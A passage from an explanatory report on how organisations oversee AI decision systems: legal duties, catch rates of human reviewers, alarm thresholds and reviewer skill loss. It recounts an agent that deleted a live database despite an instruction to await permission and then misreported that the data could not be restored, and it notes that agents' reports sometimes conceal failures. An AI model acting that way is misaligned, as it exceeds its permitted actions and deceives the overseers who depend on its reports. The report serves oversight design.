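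Neither article sets a minimum catch rate. An organisation could appoint a qualified person, give her the power to override the system, warn her about automation bias, and then allow her one minute per case. It is unsettled whether a court would accept this as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes both defining effective oversight and testing for compliance as difficult. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer controls much of that context, such as workloads and targets.

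These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and is reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For AI covered by Annex I, which lists EU product legislation, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*.

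The insurer might fall outside the rules even then. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The law firm William Fry, in *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, reads the European Commission's draft guidelines as excluding systems used solely for claims management. If the final guidelines also exclude them, the Act will require human oversight of a system that sets a patient's premium, but not of one that only recommends whether to pay for her operation.

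The GDPR may still apply. Its Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, including those that a person merely signs off. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, the model's recommendation could count as the decision if the insurer's handlers nearly always follow it.

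The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with rules that depend on whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". It permits more automated decisions but keeps tighter restrictions on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. Some US states regulate health insurers directly. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional, not an AI system, to deny care as medically unnecessary. An Arizona law passed in 2025 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial and exercise independent medical judgement.

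The Arizona rule comes closest to requiring independent evidence, and the California rule is specific about competence. But a doctor who signs hundreds of denials a day could satisfy the wording of either rule and still catch few errors, so an insurer that meets its legal duties still has to measure its catch rate.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Some critics think that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies then do harm by giving governments a reason to adopt algorithms that would otherwise look too flawed to use, and by shifting the blame for bad decisions from agencies and suppliers to the front-line staff who were supposed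 to catch the errors.

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. If it relied on human oversight as a safeguard, it would also have to provide evidence that the oversight works. The public would be able to examine the agency's case before it went ahead.

Some researchers reply that bad oversight is a reason to design it better. Gaube and colleagues, who cite Green, accept that poor arrangements can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But they define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and set out preconditions that an organisation can meet. Mitchell and colleagues think developers and deployers have left the burden of oversight to users. They want agents designed to pause at strategic points and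 help people keep track of what the system is doing.

A more practical reply is that organizations usually keep using a system after removing its reviewers. If the insurer will use its model anyway, reviewers who catch 30% of its wrongful denials prevent 150 a year. But if the insurer would have rejected the model without reviewers, the example supports Green's point about legitimacy. The reviewers would have made the model look acceptable even though 350 wrongful denials a year remained, above the limit of 300.

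The replies and the criticism are mostly compatible. Better design may raise the catch rate, and Green's rule would only require an organisation to measure that improvement before relying on it. They conflict when an organisation has no measurements yet. A government agency deciding whether to cut off benefits has good reason to follow Green and wait. A hospital with too few radiologists may do more harm by waiting, so it could reasonably start with a small trial in which every scan also gets a full human reading.

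### Testing whether a review is adequate

A review is adequate if the errors that get past it stay within the limit for each kind. To test this, an organisation needs to estimate the errors that would occur without review, calculate the catch rate that would bring them within the limits, and show that its reviewers achieve that rate at the pace they will work in practice. Burugupalli and colleagues follow the same order for AI in drug development, assessing the risk of a use before applying any controls and treating human review as a control that needs its own validation. The three hypothetical cases below have different results.

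The insurer's review of denials passes. The model makes 500 wrongful denials a year, so reviewers have to catch at least 40%, and the test with 100 planted errors suggests that they catch between 50% and 69%. One full-time handler can give each of the 10,000 denials the ten minutes allowed in the test, and no letter goes out until the handler approves it. False overrides at 1% add 95 wrongful payments, bringing the total to 1,595, below the limit of 2,700. The margin on the catch rate is not large. If the model made 600 wrongful denials a year, reviewers would have to catch 50%, which is the lower end of the interval. The insurer should plant more errors or test the model on more claims before it relies on the result for long.

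Review can also help without being sufficient. Suppose a software company's agent prepares 5,000 changes a year to a live system, and a developer must approve each one. The company estimates that 10 of these changes would destroy customers' data and will tolerate at most one such loss a year, so developers would have to catch at least 90% of the destructive changes. In a test, they catch 60 of 100 planted ones. At that rate, about four destructive changes a year would get through.

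Training and better displays are unlikely to raise the catch rate from 60% to 90%, so the company needs safeguards that don't depend on the developer's attention. It can remove the agent's permission to delete data, keep backups that the agent cannot reach, and release each change to a few customers first. If the permission rule blocks 8 of the 10 destructive changes and developers catch 60% of the other two, an average of 0.8 a year will get through.

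That figure assumes that developers are just as good at catching the changes the rule doesn't block, which may be subtler. The company should test developers on those changes. It should also base its plans on what the agent could do if a control failed. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend this because an agent's tools, passwords and network connections may let it do more than its official task requires. The backups matter most here because they would let the company recover after an interruption from a loss that would otherwise be permanent.

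In the third case, the review is nominal. A benefits office uses a model to recommend ending people's payments, and a caseworker must approve each recommendation. She receives 960 a day, which gives her 30 seconds for each. Her screen shows the model's summary but not the claimant's documents, she needs a supervisor's signature to refuse, and approved terminations take effect that night. She catches 5 of 100 planted errors, so her true catch rate is probably between about 2% and 11%. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, she receives about 19 wrong ones a day, and about 18 of them go ahead.

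The office should judge this arrangement as if the model decided alone, and use it only if the model's error rate is within the limit. Reminding the caseworker about automation bias would not give her the documents or the time to check each case. Reviewing 960 cases a day at ten minutes each would take 20 caseworkers. If the office can pay for only one, it should let the model recommend no more than 48 terminations a day, give her the claimants' files, and let her reject recommendations on her own authority. It would then have to plant errors again to find out whether careful review catches enough of them.

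## Watching the system and its reviewers after release

The insurer's review of denials passed its test, but the result applies only to the model, instructions and team of handlers that were tested, and any of these can change after release. To notice a change in time and respond to it, the insurer has to keep the right records, decide in advance how many errors should trigger an alarm, and give someone the power to stop the system.

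### What to record

The insurer should count confirmed errors by kind, because the total can stay level while wrongful denials replace wrongful payments. It also has to record how many claims the system handled. Pan and colleagues illustrate why with California's reports on self-driving test cars, in which companies rank differently by the number of times their cars left autonomous mode than by the number of times per mile driven. To calculate the rate of wrongful denials, the insurer should divide them by the total number of denials.

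| Record | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Confirmed errors of each kind | The system or the review got worse, or staff are finding more of the errors |
| Overrides | The model's error rate or the reviewers' attention changed |
| Time per review | Reviewers are rushing, or the cases got easier |
| Planted errors caught | The catch rate changed |
| Complaints and reversals | More errors are reaching patients, or more patients are appealing |
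| New model, instructions, documents or tools | Earlier test results may no longer apply |

A count of confirmed errors includes only the errors somebody found. It will rise if the insurer doubles its audits and fall if the insurer makes appeals harder, even if the system is no better or worse. The insurer should therefore record how each error was found, and estimate the error rate from random audits instead of appeals.

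The insurer should also record which version of the model and instructions produced each decision. An appeal that succeeds in June may concern a denial from February, so if the insurer sorts errors by appeal date, it could attribute them to the wrong version.

Serious errors need a fuller record. Wang and colleagues designed one for failed agent runs that covers where the error began, which later steps relied on it, what evidence contradicted it, how anyone responded, and which control could have caught it. They compared 88 runs with human labels, and in 37 they placed the start of the error before the step that people had marked as decisive. An investigator who examines only the final steps may therefore fix the wrong thing. For agents, the record should include the actual actions as well as the agent's summary. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing the two because agents' reports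 sometimes conceal failures.

### Why a low override rate can mislead

The insurer's reviewers see about 833 recommended denials a month and normally override 33 of them, or 4%. If that number fell to 13, the model might have improved, or the reviewers might have stopped paying attention:

| | Usual month | Better model | Inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials recommended | 42 | 8 | 42 |
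| Wrong denials caught | 25 (60%) | 5 (60%) | 8 (20%) |
| Correct denials overridden | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Total overrides | 33 | 13 | 13 |
| Wrongful denials sent to patients | 17 | 3 | 34 |

The insurer can distinguish the two explanations by planting errors, because it knows how many it planted. If it plants 25 over three months, reviewers who still catch 60% of errors will find about 15, and reviewers who now catch only 20% will find about 5. If the insurer treats fewer than ten catches as a sign of inattention, it will misjudge either group less than 2% of the time.

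Mitchell and colleagues suggest some earlier warning signs. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when cases get more complicated. A reviewer may also stop asking for extra information when the stakes rise. None of these proves inattention, since an experienced handler may work faster, but the insurer can use them to decide when to plant more errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining for reviewers who miss planted errors.

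They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers could then start changing how they work to improve their numbers. For example, a handler who knows that short reviews look bad can leave a file open while doing something else.

Approvals can mislead developers too. If a supplier trains its model on which recommendations reviewers approved, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a risk but did not measure it. The insurer can reduce the risk by giving the supplier answers from its expert audits instead of reviewers' approvals.

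### Setting an alarm

Suppose audits and appeals usually confirm 60 of the 200 wrongful denials that get past reviewers each year, or five a month. Some months will have more by chance. If errors occur independently and at a steady rate, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution. When *m* errors are expected, the chance of exactly *n* is:

e^(−*m*) × *m*^*n* / *n*!

With *m* at 5, the chances of 0 to 10 errors add up to 98.6%, so 11 or more will occur in about 1.4% of months. An insurer that raises an alarm at 11 can expect a false alarm about once every six years. A lower threshold detects real problems sooner but produces more false alarms:

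| Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm each month | Chance of an alarm each month if the error rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 9 errors | 6.8% | 67% |
| 11 errors | 1.4% | 42% |
| 13 errors | 0.2% | 21% |

If the error rate doubled, an alarm set at 11 errors a month would take an average of 2.4 months to go off. The insurer can add a second alarm for slower trends, set at, for example, 25 errors in three months when it expects 15. This alarm would go off about 1.1% of the time if the error rate hadn't changed, and 84% of the time if the rate had doubled throughout those three months.

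Real errors often come in clusters, which makes false alarms more common. In the self-driving data, Pan and colleagues found that the monthly counts for two of the four companies had two to three times the variance that the Poisson distribution predicts. When they allowed for this, Waymo's apparent improvement could no longer be distinguished from chance. If the insurer's counts had twice the Poisson variance, the chance of 11 or more errors in a month would be 5.9% under a common model of clustering. About half of all years would then contain a false alarm, and the insurer would have to raise the threshold to 14 to bring the monthly chance back to about 1.5%.

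The insurer should use data from past months to estimate how much its monthly error counts normally vary, and adjust the expected count when the volume of claims changes. If denials rose by 20%, it would expect six confirmed errors a month, and 11 or more would occur by chance 4.3% of the time.

A cluster may also be the first sign of a shared fault, so staff should read the cases before they dismiss an alarm as chance. The earlier rule, which suspends denials under a clause after five errors with the same cause, applies in addition to the monthly count. A single catastrophic error is enough reason to act, so the software company that tolerates one loss of customers' data a year should pause its agent after the first loss and find out what happened.

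### What to stop, and who decides

When an alarm goes off, the insurer should stop the smallest part of the system that could contain the fault. If most of the errors involve one policy clause, it can suspend the model's denials under that clause. If it can't find a common cause, it should have handlers decide every claim the model would deny, without seeing the model's recommendation. It can keep paying other claims automatically, because a rise in wrongful denials is no reason to delay correct payments. For less certain warnings, Pan and colleagues propose a graded response that starts with extra logging and escalates to pausing the system, requiring human confirmation, blocking an action or isolating the system.

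Stopping the model is practical only if people can take over the work. The model recommends about 40 denials a day, which one handler can review at ten minutes each. If deciding each case from scratch takes half an hour, the same 40 cases will take 20 hours a day and require about three handlers. An insurer that has kept only one will face pressure to ignore the alarm.

The software should stop the denials automatically when the count reaches the threshold, and a named person should decide when to restart them. If a manager had to approve the stop, wrongful denial letters could keep going out while people argued about whether the count was a fluke. The person who decides on restarting shouldn't have a target for savings or processing speed, and needs a deputy to cover absences. Before restarting, the insurer should find and fix the cause, test the system on new claims, and plant errors again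 if the review has changed.

Some survey evidence supports naming one responsible person or team. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations and scored their AI governance on a four-level scale. Those with clear ownership averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without. But the scale may itself award points for clear ownership, and McKinsey sells advice on AI governance. The scores also don't show that these organisations' systems made fewer errors.

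### How organisations oversee deployed agents

Most organisations that use agents seem to give them little autonomy. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in use or in a pilot. Of the 60 deployed systems for which they had data on this, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five.

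Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the order of the agent's tasks in advance. For example, one team's agent, which helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Other teams gave agents read-only access or made them work in an isolated copy of the live system. These restrictions help explain how agents get deployed even though developers still rank reliability and related technical problems as their main concern.

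The researchers also describe human evaluation as the primary method of checking. Of 31 deployed systems, 74% relied on it and 52% used a language model as a judge (respondents could choose more than one method). Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review its work. On two of these teams, including the insurance-approval team, the model scored its confidence in each answer, and experts checked the low-confidence answers plus a random sample of the rest. This closely resembles the arrangement proposed for the insurer.

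These figures show that people look at the output, but not how many errors they catch. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test cases with known answers and relied instead on user feedback, live monitoring and comparisons between versions. The insurance-approval team learned of some mistakes only when they caused financial losses or delayed a patient's approval. Teams also found that a newer model could break a working system, and at least one kept an old model running alongside its replacement.

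The percentages are rough, and Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues advise against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Even if the 31 systems were a random sample, the 74% figure would have a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 86%. The sample wasn't random, because many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The study ended in November 2025, so newer agents may run for longer without human intervention. Its funders included Amazon, Google, IBM and other companies that sell AI products, and several researchers work at IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

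### What firms report about inaccurate output

Larger surveys of firms give very different estimates of how often AI causes problems. In McKinsey's trust survey, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026, about 8% of organisations reported an AI-related incident. Infosys, which sells IT services, surveyed 1,500 executives and found that 95% had experienced at least one "problematic incident", according to CIO Dive.

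The wording of the question probably explains much of the gap. McKinsey's broader survey in mid-2025 asked about negative consequences instead of incidents. It had 1,993 participants, according to McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*. According to IDM's *McKinsey*, 51% of respondents reported at least one negative consequence and 30% reported one from inaccuracy. The 30% is the most relevant figure here, but it includes everyone who had seen such a problem, whether once or every day.

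There is no newer McKinsey figure to compare it with. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reported which risks respondents' organisations were working to reduce, but not how many had suffered harm from inaccurate output.

The consulting firm EY surveyed 975 executives at companies with annual sales above $1 billion, and nearly all reported some financial loss from AI. Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) puts the total at $4.4 billion and lists compliance failures, flawed outputs and bias among the common causes. EY put the average loss at over $4.4 million and reported that companies with measures such as real-time monitoring faced far fewer risks. EY sells advice on AI governance, so it stands to gain from both findings.

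The question closest to the insurer's problem is whether errors got past the people meant to catch them. Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) reports that 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached an external audience or the board. Yet 84% were at least somewhat confident in AI output without human review. The survey covered more than 2,000 professionals, including over 800 senior executives, according to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*. Workiva paid for the survey and sells reporting software that it markets as audit-ready.

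Some firms may report few errors because they don't look for them. KPMG (2026), another firm that sells AI advice, surveyed finance departments and found that only 29% of the organisations tracked where their use of AI failed. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), a poll of technology leaders, found that 52% of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight. Organisations should not base their expected error rates on surveys like these. The insurer's audit of 1,000 automated claims would be a better guide.

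### Three failures and the missing checks

Well-documented failures are more useful for finding missing checks than for estimating how often systems fail. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and a colleague signed a filing that cited cases that did not exist. The colleague was nominally the reviewer but hadn't looked up the cases. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. The missing check was a search of an independent legal database. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

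Such cases have become common, and the public tracker cited earlier lists 2,203. The reviewer is usually easy to identify, because a lawyer or self-represented litigant has to sign the filing.

In 2025, readers of a Deloitte report for Australia's employment department found the nonexistent references and fabricated court quotation described at the start. The Deloitte team that issued the report and the department that accepted and published it were its nominal reviewers. Looking up each source would have exposed the errors. Deloitte corrected the report and agreed to repay the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. The revised version disclosed the use of a language model, but Pan, Hong and Xie call the errors only "apparent" AI errors.

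The deleted database is a different kind of failure, because checking the finished work would have come too late. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent and had told it to make no further changes without his permission. He was the nominal reviewer, but the agent could write to the live database, and it deleted records on more than 1,000 executives and companies. It then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore them. The system lacked a permission rule, enforced by software, to keep the agent away from live data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

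We can't estimate from these three cases how often AI systems fail or how often reviewers miss errors. Nobody knows how many court filings lawyers prepared with AI, how many errors they corrected before filing, or how many false citations went unnoticed. Pan, Hong and Xie therefore use cases like these to classify causes and don't calculate rates from them. The insurer can likewise use them to ask whether its own reviewers would have caught the error and whether its software would have blocked the action.

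### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Alarms and planted errors both depend on people who can still do the work themselves. The best-known evidence that AI may erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). The doctors still did some examinations without AI, and the researchers compared those from the three months after its introduction with examinations from the three months before.

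The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (of 648). The 95% confidence interval for this drop of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Critics pointed out that something other than AI may have caused the drop in detection. The study was observational, so the patients before and after may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for. The centres also became busier, with 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths even if their skill hadn't changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised over thousands of procedures.

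Another figure from the study fits the critics' explanation. Doctors using AI found adenomas in about 25% of examinations, also below the 28.4% before AI arrived. If AI helps doctors find growths, the later patients may have had fewer of them, or busier doctors may have searched less carefully. But the doctors may also have lost enough skill to do worse even with help, so this figure doesn't settle the question. The study's measure of how well doctors worked alone also doesn't show how often they would catch the AI's mistakes.

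The other evidence is less direct. In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research on AI and critical thinking, and argued that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They cite initial evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' accounts of finding it hard to stay engaged. An essay writer's brain activity is weak evidence of whether a claims handler will notice a misread clause, and developers may misjudge their own abilities. Skill loss among reviewers is plausible, but we can't tell from this evidence how large or lasting it is.

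One objection is that people will adapt to overseeing agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine evaluate results, while people using an agent have to authorise actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds. This is a good reason to expect overseeing agents to be harder, but only a study that follows reviewers for years could show whether they adapt.

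Besides the rotation and unaided practice mentioned earlier, they propose several remedies:

- **Training.** Reviewers learn which errors to expect, how to tell fluent output from correct output, and how to notice when their own attention is slipping. Experts also receive refresher training in the underlying job.
- **Scheduling.** Reviewers take enforced breaks and share long periods of oversight with others.
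- **Design.** The software asks for the reviewer's own judgement first, or lets the reviewer decide whether to see the AI's answer at all.
- **Roles.** The organisation rewards careful review and doesn't assign it to anyone who benefits from an approval.

Mitchell and colleagues drew these remedies from earlier research and added some of their own, but they didn't test them together. They also acknowledge that users may dislike tools that make them rely less on AI. The easiest remedies, breaks and unaided practice, are worth adopting anyway because they do little harm if skill loss turns out to be small.

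A large benefits office could test whether unaided practice helps caseworkers catch errors. It could randomly assign half of its 20 caseworkers to spend one day a week on unaided cases, then compare the two groups' catch rates on planted errors after a year. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of the colonoscopy study, but with 20 people the test could detect only a large difference. The insurer can't run this comparison because it has only one handler reviewing denials. It can rotate three handlers through that job and have the other two decide claims without the model. This would keep all three in practice and give the insurer enough people to take over when an alarm stops the system.
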